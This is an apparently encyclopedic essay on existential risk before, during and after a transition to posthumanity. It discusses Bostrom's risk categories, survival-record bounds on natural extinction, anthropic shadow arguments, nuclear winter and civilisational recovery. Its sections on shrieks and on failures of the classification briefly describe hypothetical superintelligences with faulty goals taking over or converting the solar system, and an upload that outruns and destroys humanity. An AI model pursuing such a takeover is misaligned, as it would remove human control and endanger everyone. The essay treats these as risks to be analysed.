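# Existential risk before, during and after a transition to posthumanity

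## What do posthumanity and existential risk mean, and which catastrophes belong to which stage?

Existential risk is the danger of a catastrophe that would kill everyone or permanently deprive the survivors of most of what the future could have held. Posthumanity is a condition in which people, or whatever succeeds them, have capacities far beyond the present human range, such as lives of many centuries or intellects above that of anyone now alive. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) thought humanity might be close to becoming posthuman and asked where along the way an existential catastrophe could occur.

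The danger of permanent catastrophe could be greatest before, during or after a transition to posthumanity. Three technologies dominate the discussion because each might help bring about the transition and might also end in disaster. Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts, genomes and organisms. Advanced nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing, means machines that build objects atom by atom to a design, possibly including copies of themselves. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence would go further, greatly exceeding the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

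### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people a disaster affects and how badly it affects each of them. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. A thinning ozone layer is global because it affects everyone, but humanity can endure it. Existential risks are both global and terminal, where "terminal" covers irreversible crippling as well as death.

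Whether a disaster counts as existential depends largely on whether it is permanent. Bostrom classed a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as an endurable disaster, horrible as it would be, because humanity could eventually recover. The same regime would be an existential catastrophe if it spanned the world and nobody could ever overthrow it. This is usually called lock-in, which means that a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. Bostrom also excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because it might destroy the cities it hit without ending humankind's prospects.

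The probability of an existential risk here means how likely a reasonable person should think the disaster is, given the available evidence. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because the people who had to decide could not rule the disaster out. A stage of the future can therefore be risky partly because little is known about it.

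### When posthumanity begins

The 2002 paper defines posthumanity in a footnote, as a society of technologically highly enhanced beings. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replaced the footnote with a checklist. A condition is posthuman if it has at least one of these features:

- more than a trillion people;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
- a large share of the population with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum;
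- near-complete control over sensory input, for most people most of the time;
- psychological suffering so reduced that it is rare;
- any other change as profound as one of these.

Humanity needs to meet only one of these conditions to count as posthuman, so the boundary is easier to cross than the word suggests. Bostrom calculated that a person who kept the mortality rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years. A cure for ageing could therefore be enough, even if it made no one cleverer. Uploading means transferring a human mind to a computer by scanning the brain and running a model of its network of neurons. It would probably meet several conditions at once, since software minds could multiply quickly, need not age, and would live in whatever surroundings their programmers chose. A population of a trillion unenhanced people would also count, so the list does not require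 any change to human nature.

Bostrom conceded that the list is vague and arbitrary, and the population threshold illustrates this. A trillion people would be about 150 times the 6.6 billion alive when he was writing. But the population had already grown about 1,300-fold from the roughly 5 million people alive 10,000 years ago. Humanity has therefore already grown proportionally more than it would need to grow to become posthuman by this measure, and few people would say that this growth made it a different kind of thing.

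The list also doesn't give a date. Long lives might come in one century, and greatly enhanced intellects several centuries later or not at all. Bostrom drew two curves, one showing a gradual climb into the posthuman region and the other an abrupt leap, known as the singularity hypothesis. The threshold is therefore best understood as the period in which posthuman capability first appears and somebody or something settles who controls it. This period might last a few years on the steep curve, but on the gradual one it could outlast many generations, and people living through it might not agree that it had started. A posthuman civilisation could also fall back into a human condition, so the transition could happen more than once.

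### Dangers that accumulate and dangers run once

Because the stages differ so much in length, comparing them requires distinguishing state risks from transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as a condition does. For example, each additional year with an untreated heart defect brings another year of danger. A transition risk comes from passing from one condition to another. Surgery to repair the defect may kill the patient, but the patient faces that danger only once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses nearly the same analogy, comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

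*State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives asteroids as the standard state risk. Without any effort at deflection, a large asteroid is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029. The entry's clearest example of a transition risk is AI, because the danger begins only when the transition does and does not generally grow with the transition's length. The entry infers that most existential risk comes from entering new states, because natural risks tend to be state risks, man-made risks tend to be transition risks, and man-made risks are much larger. But the correlation between man-made risks and transition risks is weaker than this inference requires. Nuclear arsenals, for example, are man-made, yet the danger of accidental war lasts for as long as countries keep them on alert.

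A hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a unit of time, given survival up to then. Life insurers use a different rate for each age, because an 80-year-old is much more likely to die within a year than a 20-year-old. If the rate is a constant *h* per year, the probability of surviving *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government, assumed an extinction rate of 0.1% a year. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, points out that this amounts to 9.5% over a century.

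Over a thousand years, the same rate gives a 63% chance of extinction. About 223 years at that rate are as dangerous as a single transition with a one-in-five chance of disaster. "The most dangerous stage" can therefore mean the stage with the highest rate or the one with the largest total risk. A stage that lasts long enough may have the largest total even if its rate is always far below the highest.

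In the same paper, Bostrom compares humanity's present condition, which he thinks is transitional, to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay on the launch pad or in space for a long time, but in between it burns fuel that will run out. Saving fuel to hover would only briefly delay its fall. The idea is close to what other writers call the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The analogy assumes that humanity can reach a stable state, which needs a separate argument.

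### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom's 2002 paper divides existential catastrophes into four classes, with names adapted from T. S. Eliot. The classes roughly follow the stages because three of the definitions mention posthumanity.

A bang is the relatively sudden extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, by accident or by a deliberate act. Bostrom lists eleven possible causes, roughly from most to least probable, starting with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war. A badly programmed superintelligence is fourth and an engineered virus fifth, while asteroids and runaway global warming come last. Many of these could happen to humanity as it is now.

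In a crunch, human life continues but can never move beyond the human stage to posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse after using up the coal, oil and ores it would need to rebuild. A world government might halt technological progress and make itself impossible to overthrow. Or becoming posthuman might be too difficult technically.

A shriek happens during the transition, when some form of posthumanity arrives but is an extremely narrow part of what was possible and desirable. A whimper happens after the transition, when a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably evolves until what people value has vanished or almost vanished. Bostrom gave two causes of whimpers: evolutionary competition among posthuman beings and conquest by hostile aliens. Running out of usable energy in the very distant future does not count, since a civilisation that lasted that long would have realised a good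 part of its potential.

Bostrom judged a crunch much less probable than a bang. The 2002 paper considers each cause separately and gives rather thin support for this judgement. For example, it says genetic decline would take so many generations that other developments would overtake it. The 2009 paper makes a fuller case. In a permanent collapse, people would survive but never rebuild, and Bostrom found it hard to think of a plausible way for that to happen. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery is even harder to explain, because the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every civilisation but too weak to kill everyone, and no civilisation could ever find a way to avoid it.

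A plateau would be permanent only if something stopped progress. The laws of physics do not seem to forbid a posthuman condition. If people can break the work into steps that are each feasible, difficulty alone only delays progress. To stop it, difficulty would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence alike. A decision to stop would have to bind every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom added that the surveillance or mind control that could enforce such a decision might change human life so deeply that the result would itself count as posthuman.

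These points rest on the idea that the human condition occupies a narrow band between extinction and posthumanity. If each cycle or century brings some chance of leaving that band, and the chance does not shrink towards zero fast enough, humanity will eventually leave it. The argument is good, but it doesn't show whether that happens through extinction or posthumanity. A civilisation that oscillates for ten millennia and then dies out has avoided a permanent crunch only by going extinct. Bostrom also allowed that a very stable political order with strong surveillance powers would last longer than a cycle of collapses, so his reasons apply least to a crunch caused by lock-in below the posthuman level.

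Bostrom called the probability of shrieks substantial. He gave no figure for any class; his one number, at least 25%, covers existential disaster of every kind. His case rests on three scenarios in which power is concentrated. An uploaded mind might repeatedly use its intelligence to make itself smarter, until it outran everyone still at a human level and could keep others from uploading if it wished. A superintelligence with faulty goals might take over. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence might fix the shape of the posthuman world by its own religious or moral convictions. In all three, one party decides what the posthuman world will be, and nobody else is strong enough to correct it. The scenarios are coherent, but they depend on sudden change. Bostrom supposes that the runaway process could be fast enough to leave everybody else behind, but he does not try to show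 that it would be. Someone who expects the shallow curve has less reason to think shrieks so likely.

### The revision of 2013

Eleven years later Bostrom replaced the four classes with four others. Human extinction means that humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches it. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that permanently limits it to a small part of the possible value. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches it with good prospects, but later events permanently ruin them.

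The term "technological maturity" replaces "posthumanity" throughout. It means having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible level. Bostrom's examples include colonising space on a large scale with self-replicating probes, thoroughly redesigning human biology, and building superintelligent minds. A civilisation is mature if it could do these things quickly and easily once it decided to, even if it never does.

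The revision improves on the checklist of five arbitrary conditions, plus a sixth that lets in anything comparable, by replacing it with a single scale that has a maximum. Nobody has to decide how enhanced a being must be to count as posthuman. Extinction and stagnation become matters of fact, which people with different values could in principle agree on, while Bostrom acknowledges that the other two classes depend on a value judgement. The revision also splits the old class of whimpers in a way that matters for comparing stages.

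A civilisation might reach maturity divided into competing factions, perhaps having missed its last chance to form a singleton. A singleton is a world order with a single highest-level decision-maker, which could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. The divided civilisation might do well for a while before competition gradually destroys everything of value. Bostrom classed this outcome as a whimper in 2002, but in 2013 he classed it as a flawed realisation of the ephemeral kind, because the flaw was there from the start and made the decline inevitable. Ruin by hostile aliens who arrive unforeseen still counts as later ruin.

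| Class of 2002 | Nearest class of 2013 | When the loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction | Any time (2002); before maturity (2013) |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation | Before the threshold, and for good |
| Shriek | Flawed realisation, "unconsummated" (mature technology put to poor use) | At the threshold |
| Whimper | Flawed realisation, "ephemeral", or subsequent ruination | After the threshold |

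The new boundary also comes later than the old one. People who lived for 600 years but had stopped inventing, far below the feasible maximum, would be posthuman by the 2009 checklist but permanently stagnant by the 2013 scheme. The gap between the boundaries depends mainly on superintelligence. A machine civilisation that can quickly invent the missing technologies already counts as mature, so with an early superintelligence, the two boundaries would be reached at almost the same time. If posthumanity comes through medicine alone, centuries might separate them, and a disaster in that period would come after posthumanity but before maturity.

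### Where the sorting fails

Bostrom's 2002 paper lists badly programmed superintelligence twice, as a bang and as a shriek. In the bang, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the shriek, a superintelligence takes over and pursues faulty goals that its makers gave it by mistake. The two scenarios are hardly distinct, since the same error could lead to either, depending on what the goals happen to preserve. In a footnote to the crunches, Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. He doubts that this could count as a crunch (the note says "whimper", apparently in error), because a machine that powerful would normally be a form of posthumanity itself, which would make the outcome a shriek.

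The difficulty raised by the footnote also affects the definition of a bang. A bang is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, so if an intelligent machine from Earth killed everyone, the definition, taken literally, would not count this as extinction. The 2013 wording makes the problem worse, because it defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life and "intelligent" as able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Under these definitions, if machines exterminated the human species and went on to master nature, humanity would have reached technological maturity, though presumably in a flawed way. Bostrom gives a similar example of flawed realisation, in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence but has no conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy the wealth.

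Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, pressed the point further with a case in which scientists upload the mind of a religious extremist. The upload copies itself, the copies build on one another's improvements until they far surpass ordinary people, and they destroy the human species. They then colonise the cosmos and live in wealth and happiness. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, on a transhumanist view (one that favours using technology to outgrow human limits), fulfilled its potential, so this is not an existential catastrophe under the 2002 definition. Torres argued that defining existential risk as the extinction of *Homo sapiens* fails in the opposite direction, because the gradual evolution of our species into a wiser and kinder one would then count as a catastrophe. Torres tentatively proposed tying the definition to the present population, or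 to any future population that people now care about. This handles both cases, but what counts as an existential catastrophe then varies with who is doing the caring.

Extinction can also happen at more than one stage. The definition of a bang makes no reference to posthumanity, and a collapse of the vacuum state of space, one of the physics disasters on Bostrom's list, would kill a posthuman civilisation as surely as a human one. But if aliens set off such a collapse after humanity's descendants had spread between galaxies, Bostrom's 2002 paper would class it as a whimper, because the destruction would take so long to cross their territory. The same physical event would therefore change class with the size of the civilisation it destroyed. The 2013 scheme avoids this by restricting "extinction" to the time before maturity, but that changes only the label, and the danger remains.

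A more serious problem for ranking the stages is that a catastrophe can become unavoidable before anyone feels the loss. Bostrom noted in 2002 that near-term choices may put civilisation on a track that leads to a whimper, and that a race to colonise space may be impossible to halt once it has begun. Such a disaster belongs to the posthuman stage if we classify it by when the damage appears, but to the threshold or the years before if we classify it by when someone could still have prevented it. The second method is the useful one for deciding what to do, and it moves a good deal of danger from the late stages to the earlier ones.

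The boundaries can also depend on whose values define "desirable". Many people now alive would like to become posthuman themselves. If "desirable" means desirable to them, Bostrom observed, then even a perfectly smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost all of them would have died before it came, unless they had been saved by life extension or by having their bodies frozen for later revival. On that view, the 150,000 deaths of an ordinary day are already part of an existential disaster, and delay, which looks like caution on most other accounts, is one of the catastrophes. Bostrom declined to say whether the view is right.

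### The dispute over the ideal

A crunch counts as a catastrophe simply because posthumanity never comes. Bostrom accepted that, under his definitions, a humanity that never developed technological civilisation would have suffered an existential disaster, and that without technology it would have no chance of avoiding one. A contented farming world that lasted until the sun made the Earth uninhabitable, which many people would call a success, would therefore belong in the same category as a planet emptied by war.

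Torres traced the problem to the word "potential". For a transhumanist, fulfilling it means becoming posthuman, with ever more productivity, information processing and growth. An anarcho-primitivist, who wants people to return to hunting and gathering, might say that humanity will fulfil its potential only by giving those things up. Others might prefer to measure a nation's happiness, as Bhutan does. Torres held that no facts could settle such a dispute, so the definition depends on one side's ideal.

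Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, made the charge more broadly. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and in Højme's reading each of the four classes is a calamity because it curtails the transhumanist project or wipes out humanity before the project succeeds. Drawing on the critical theorists Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, Højme objected to the assumption that all of humanity, including future beings quite unlike present people, shares one set of values. He argued that concern for "Earth-originating intelligent life" in the abstract leaves little room for the lives people are actually living.

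This reading of the four classes is partly wrong. It fits crunches exactly but whimpers badly, since in a whimper posthumanity has already arrived and the disaster is the loss of things that people value. If Bostrom had wanted posthumanity no matter what was lost, he would have had no reason to list shrieks and whimpers. But the question of whose values define the loss remains, and it is more pressing for those two classes because their definitions refer to what is desirable or to "the things we value".

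Bostrom's later writings contain a reply, though he did not write it as one. His 2013 definition refers to the potential for "desirable future development", which leaves open what is desirable. His 2009 paper used nearly the same phrase, but Torres, writing in 2015, quoted the 2002 wording. Bostrom says that present ideas about value may well be confused, and that people may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. He concludes that humanity should keep its options open and aim for a future in which its successors have more knowledge and power than people do now and are inclined to use them wisely. He also cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who bases concern for the future on loyalty to shared human projects such as justice, knowledge and art, none of which requires an enhanced body or a 500-year life.

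The reply succeeds for flawed realisation, where anyone can supply their own account of the flaw. It is harder to defend for permanent stagnation, which Bostrom defines without reference to value. On his definition, a humanity that never reaches technological maturity has stagnated, however happy it is. He could answer that maturity is only an ability, and that a mature civilisation would be free to live simply. But he calls the failure to reach maturity an enormous loss because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, which will persuade only those who think that adding good lives makes the world better. He adds that permanently ruling out the transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. So the revision leaves open what humanity should do with near-total control over nature, but keeps the assumption that humanity ought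 to acquire that control.

Bostrom also writes that an existential catastrophe need not, by definition, be bad all things considered. A primitivist could therefore agree that a world of hunter-gatherers is an existential catastrophe in the technical sense and still welcome it. This defends the classification, but only by giving up the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe", and it doesn't settle the same disagreement when the stages are compared. Someone who sees no loss in remaining human will exclude most crunches from the risks before the transition, and may count the transition itself as a loss even if it goes exactly as Bostrom would hope.

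## How dangerous is it to stay short of the threshold?

If humanity never becomes posthuman, or takes many thousands of years to do so, it remains exposed to everything that can already kill it. Most of these dangers are state risks, so the total risk depends on the annual rate and on how long people wait. Asteroids, volcanoes and disease have threatened humans for as long as humans have existed, and our survival lets us estimate an upper limit on how dangerous they are. The evidence about nuclear weapons is much weaker because they have existed only since 1945.

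### The record of survival

Researchers cannot estimate the natural extinction rate of *Homo sapiens* from past extinctions of the species, because there have been none. Adding up the known natural hazards would miss any that scientists have not discovered. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids both problems by using the age of the species. If the extinction rate is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving for *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At 0.1% a year, the rate the Stern Review assumed, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−200), or roughly 1 in 10⁸⁷. Humans have lasted about that long, so the natural rate must be far lower.

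To find out how much lower, they compared each candidate rate with a baseline of 1 in 100 million a year, at which survival until now was almost certain. They ruled out a rate if it made 200,000 years of survival a million times less likely than the baseline did. Solving e^(−200,000*μ*) = 10⁻⁶ gives an annual rate of *μ* = 13.8 ÷ 200,000 = 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,500, which they state as 1 in 14,000. A looser test, which rules out rates that make survival only ten times less likely, gives *μ* = 2.30 ÷ 200,000 = 0.0000115, or 1 in 87,000. Both figures are correct, but the second is only a probable ceiling.

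Small annual risks add up over long periods. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of extinction is 0.71% over a century (1 − (1 − 1/14,000)¹⁰⁰) and 51% over 10,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it is 0.11% over a century and 10.9% over 10,000 years. A third bound, from the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, is 1 in 870,000 a year.

| Ceiling on the annual rate | Record and test | Per century | Per 10,000 years |
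|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | *Homo sapiens*, a million to one | 0.71% | 51% |
| 1 in 87,000 | *Homo sapiens*, ten to one | 0.11% | 10.9% |
| 1 in 870,000 | Genus *Homo*, ten to one | 0.011% | 1.1% |

All three figures are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The 51% means only that the record of one species is too little evidence to rule out any lower figure with near certainty, and other evidence suggests that the true rate is well below it. The highest median rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The bound from the genus deserves more caution than the other two, because the genus survived while several of its species died out, and a group of species is less likely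 to die out than the single one that is left.

The known hazards fit this picture, with one apparent exception. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about every 6 million years, and the enormous lava flows associated with mass extinctions occur every 20 to 30 million years. But by one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years, a rate nearly as high as the strictest ceiling on the extinction rate. If so, *Homo sapiens* has already survived about a dozen. The most severe, at Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, was once thought to have nearly wiped humans out, but communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no population crash at that time.

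Natural disease is less of an extinction risk than its history might suggest. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites an estimate that epidemics carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but he knew of no credible work describing how a natural pandemic could by itself kill everyone. It would have to reach nearly every community and kill or sterilise nearly everyone in each. This assessment does not cover engineered pathogens.

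The main weakness of the bounds is that they apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that old threats may interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this and show how large the effect would have to be. Someone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or at least 870 times on the tightest bound.

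The bounds also cover only extinction. Hunter-gatherers could survive an eruption that would destroy a society dependent on grain harvests and electricity. Farming is only about 10,000 years old. Applying the ten-to-one test to that period gives an upper bound of 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century, for natural disasters that would end civilisation everywhere. The actual risk may well be lower, but civilisation's record is too short to prove it.

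### Can survivors trust their own record?

Any species that can study its own past has survived so far. If a thousand intelligent species had arisen and 999 had died young, members of the last one would still find that their own species had always survived. Bostrom warned in 2002 that past survival might therefore be no reason to expect future survival. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that historical frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers.

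In the main example, each period has a one-in-two chance of a giant eruption, and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption. The chance that a period has an eruption and humanity survives it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, while the chance of no eruption is 0.5. Among periods that end with humanity alive, only 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or 1 in 11, contain an eruption. Survivors who counted past eruptions would therefore, on average, underestimate their true frequency by a factor of 5.5.

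Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether an effect of this kind could invalidate their bounds. They assumed that early humans had to pass a further step, such as language or science, before anyone could study the fossil record, and recalculated the bounds given that someone did study it. In their first model, the step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if it would normally take billions of years, the strict ceiling rises only from 1 in 14,500 to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser one from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

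The bias stays small because species that survive a high extinction rate by luck will mostly have short histories. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years and the step typically takes a million. The few species that complete the step will mostly have done so after about 1,000 years. People who find 200,000 years of history behind them are therefore unlikely to be living under such a high extinction rate.

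This reasoning fails if the step cannot come early. In the extreme model, science always takes 200,000 years, so every scientist finds at least that much history whatever the extinction rate is. Other models approach this result if they require many steps in sequence, or if the chance of the step rises steeply with time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found such models implausible because they allow almost no random variation in timing. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million, apparently an error). Someone who relies on that much luck should hesitate to call an early start for science even less likely. Some archaeological evidence also suggests that timing varied. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread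 in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, went further and argued that there is no bias to correct. He accepts the calculation that yields 5.5, but it starts from a known eruption rate and predicts what survivors will see. Survivors have to infer the rate from what they know, including the fact that they survived. In the example, humanity's chance of surviving one period is 0.55, so its chance of surviving 20 is about 1 in 156,000. If the true eruption rate were the observed 1 in 11, the chance of surviving 20 periods would be 18%. Long survival favours the lower rate so strongly that it cancels the undercount.

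In the case of humanity's age, people know that their species has lasted 200,000 years and that observers arose within that time. The probability of both is e^(−*μt*) multiplied by the chance that observers arise within 200,000 years if the species survives. That second chance does not depend on *μ*, so it does not affect the comparison between rates, and the original bounds stand, even in the fixed-time model. Thomas thinks Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were wrong to take for granted that humans lasted long enough to become observers, because this survival is itself evidence of a low rate.

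To show that the inference doesn't depend on who makes it, Thomas imagines a Martian who was never at risk from Earth's volcanoes but knows everything that people on Earth know about their history. She finds life on Earth when she could have found a dead planet, so she would infer a low rate of catastrophic eruptions. Thomas sees no reason why an Earthling with the same facts should infer anything else. The argument's weak point is its assumption about where reasoning should start. If people should first imagine knowing only that they are somebody, without knowing who, then hypotheses that differ in how many people ever live can gain or lose probability when they learn who they are. Thomas would rather keep the ordinary rule that belief should follow known chances, and he expects critics to contest this.

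His position seems stronger, since it assumes nothing special about catastrophes that kill observers. But the dispute has little effect on estimates of the natural extinction rate, because the bounds hold on his view and change by less than a factor of two in the first model of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. It matters more for evidence that goes back billions of years, where it is much more plausible that observers could not have arisen early.

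### Nuclear war

The survival record is almost useless for estimating the risk of extinction from nuclear weapons. At a constant risk of 2.30 ÷ 80, or nearly 3% a year, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving the past eighty years. That gives a rough ceiling, but we could have ruled out higher risks without the calculation. A more useful estimate has to come from how likely a nuclear war is and how likely such a war would be to cause extinction.

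Snyder-Beattie and colleagues roughly compare the risk of extinction from nuclear war with the risk from natural causes. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the lower figure would make the risk of extinction in 1962 1 in 3,000, more than four times their 1-in-14,000 ceiling on annual natural risk. But 1962 was exceptional. If a crisis that dangerous came once a century and the other years were safe, the average would be 1 in 300,000 a year, below even their lower ceiling of 1 in 87,000. The comparison shows that nuclear risk could easily exceed natural risk, but the one-in-a-thousand chance that a nuclear war causes extinction is an assumption.

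The most plausible way for a nuclear war to threaten everyone is a nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing crops to fail. Estimates of the severity differ. Xia and colleagues (2022), whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, estimated more than 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion from one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predicted milder effects because there would be less soot and it would spread less.

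Everything later in the calculation depends on the amount of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations with 5 million tonnes for an India–Pakistan war and 150 million for a US–Russian one to study a further harm, the change in ultraviolet radiation at the ground. These simulations show what would follow if that much soot rose high into the atmosphere. Whether it would depends on how much material would burn and how far the plumes would rise, which has to be estimated separately.

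*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report commissioned by the US Congress, did not resolve the disagreement. The committee found major uncertainties at every stage from detonation to social effects, and recommended that research groups run their models on common cases to make the results comparable. The report left out radioactive fallout. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) also describes scientists as divided.

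The disagreement is mostly about how many billions would die. Even 5 billion deaths would leave more than 3 billion survivors, spread unevenly around the world. *No Place to Hide?* notes that nuclear powers and their allies are concentrated in the Northern Hemisphere, that many remote islands are unlikely targets, and that the Southern Hemisphere might fare better. To cause extinction, a nuclear war would also have to kill the people in these places, or leave groups too small and scattered to sustain themselves. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with anything else.

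That is a reasonable reading of the present evidence, though today's arsenals may be a poor guide to a future that lasts thousands of years. The world had more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that the world had about ten times as much plutonium as its warheads contained, and that other states might one day start a larger arms race than the Cold War's. A humanity that stays at roughly its present level of technology faces that possibility indefinitely.

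The evidence on climate change is also hard to interpret. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill judged the direct risk of extinction very low, while Kemp and colleagues (2022) called the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". In one model, very high levels of carbon dioxide break up some low clouds, which adds another 8°C of warming, but the modellers stress the uncertainty. As with nuclear war, researchers can explain how climate change might cause mass death far better than they can explain how it might cause extinction.

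### Whether civilisation would recover

A war or famine that left survivors would be an existential catastrophe only if they never recovered. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, an analysis of how long technological civilisations last, accounts for recovery by multiplying the annual probability of a full-scale nuclear exchange by the probability that the exchange ends detectable technology for a very long time. Its headline results use a value of about 1 for the second probability. Lowering it to 0.5 would roughly double the median survival time. According to the paper, the evidence for this probability is much weaker than the evidence for the chance of war.

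A value near 1 is hard to justify. Studies of nuclear winter usually model the climate for about a decade after the war, and famine in those years is not evidence that the survivors' descendants will still lack industry thousands of years later.

The best argument that a collapse would be permanent is Bostrom's. Earlier societies industrialised with coal, oil and ores that they could reach using simple tools, and industrial civilisation has been using up the most accessible deposits. Survivors might therefore be unable to fuel enough steam engines, even if they knew what one was. Bostrom added that preserved knowledge would make recovery easier, since nobody would have to rediscover what was possible. The argument is also stronger for fuels than for metals, because burnt coal is gone, while survivors could reuse much of the metal in ruined cities as scrap, which is often purer than the ore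 it came from.

The survivors would not have to hurry, either. They would live much as their ancestors did, so the bounds on natural extinction risk would apply to them better than to people today. If recovery took 10,000 years, about as long as the first rise from farming to industry, the risk of natural extinction in the meantime would probably be at most 11%. It could be higher if the war had poisoned the land or left very few people, and Bostrom was unsure whether people in stone-age conditions would be more resilient than other animals. Depleted fossil fuels would therefore be serious mainly if they made recovery impossible. Having to use charcoal and water power might make recovery much slower without preventing it.

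A civilisation that recovered to its former level would regain the ability to build nuclear weapons, so it would face the original danger again. Each new collapse would bring another chance that too few people would survive to recover.

### Stagnation without collapse

Development could also stop without a disaster, either because the remaining steps prove too difficult (technological arrest) or because of a political halt. Bostrom imagined a religious or ecological movement that came to dominate the world and used advanced surveillance or mind control to make its government immune to revolt. He compared the result to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

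He also allowed that stagnation could persist without anyone having chosen it. Many regions have had great difficulty building institutions that support growth, and in many places progress has stopped or reversed for long periods. This is evidence that growth is not automatic, but these cases were local, and a stagnant society could learn from its neighbours or lose out to them. Permanent stagnation would require the whole world to stop at once, so a world government is the more convincing cause.

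The two forms carry different dangers. Under technological arrest, rival states would keep their nuclear weapons for as long as the arrest lasted. A world government strong enough to stop research could probably also disarm everyone, which might make human life longer and safer than it is now. Under Bostrom's definition, this world would still be an existential catastrophe, but someone who sees no loss in remaining human might welcome it as protection against extinction if the government were decent.

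Stagnation is therefore dangerous mostly if it is permanent, and permanence is the hardest part to show. A 500-year pause under an oppressive government would be terrible, but it would add only about 3.5% to the chance of extinction from natural causes, using the strictest upper bound on that risk.

### Must civilisation succumb eventually?

If a civilisation's annual existential risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, its chance of survival shrinks towards zero over a long enough time. This applies to a posthuman civilisation as well as to one that stays short of the threshold, so the prospect of eventually succumbing is a reason to make the transition only if the transition lowers the annual risk.

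"Eventually" could also be a very long time. At a constant extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 60,000 years. That rises to about 600,000 years at 1 in 870,000, and falls to 9,700 years at the highest ceiling, 1 in 14,000. Since these rates are ceilings, humanity would probably last longer if it faced only natural hazards. A transition with a one-in-five chance of disaster would be as dangerous as 19,000 years of natural risk at the middle rate. The natural record therefore supports the claim over geological time, but gives little reason to hurry over the next few centuries.

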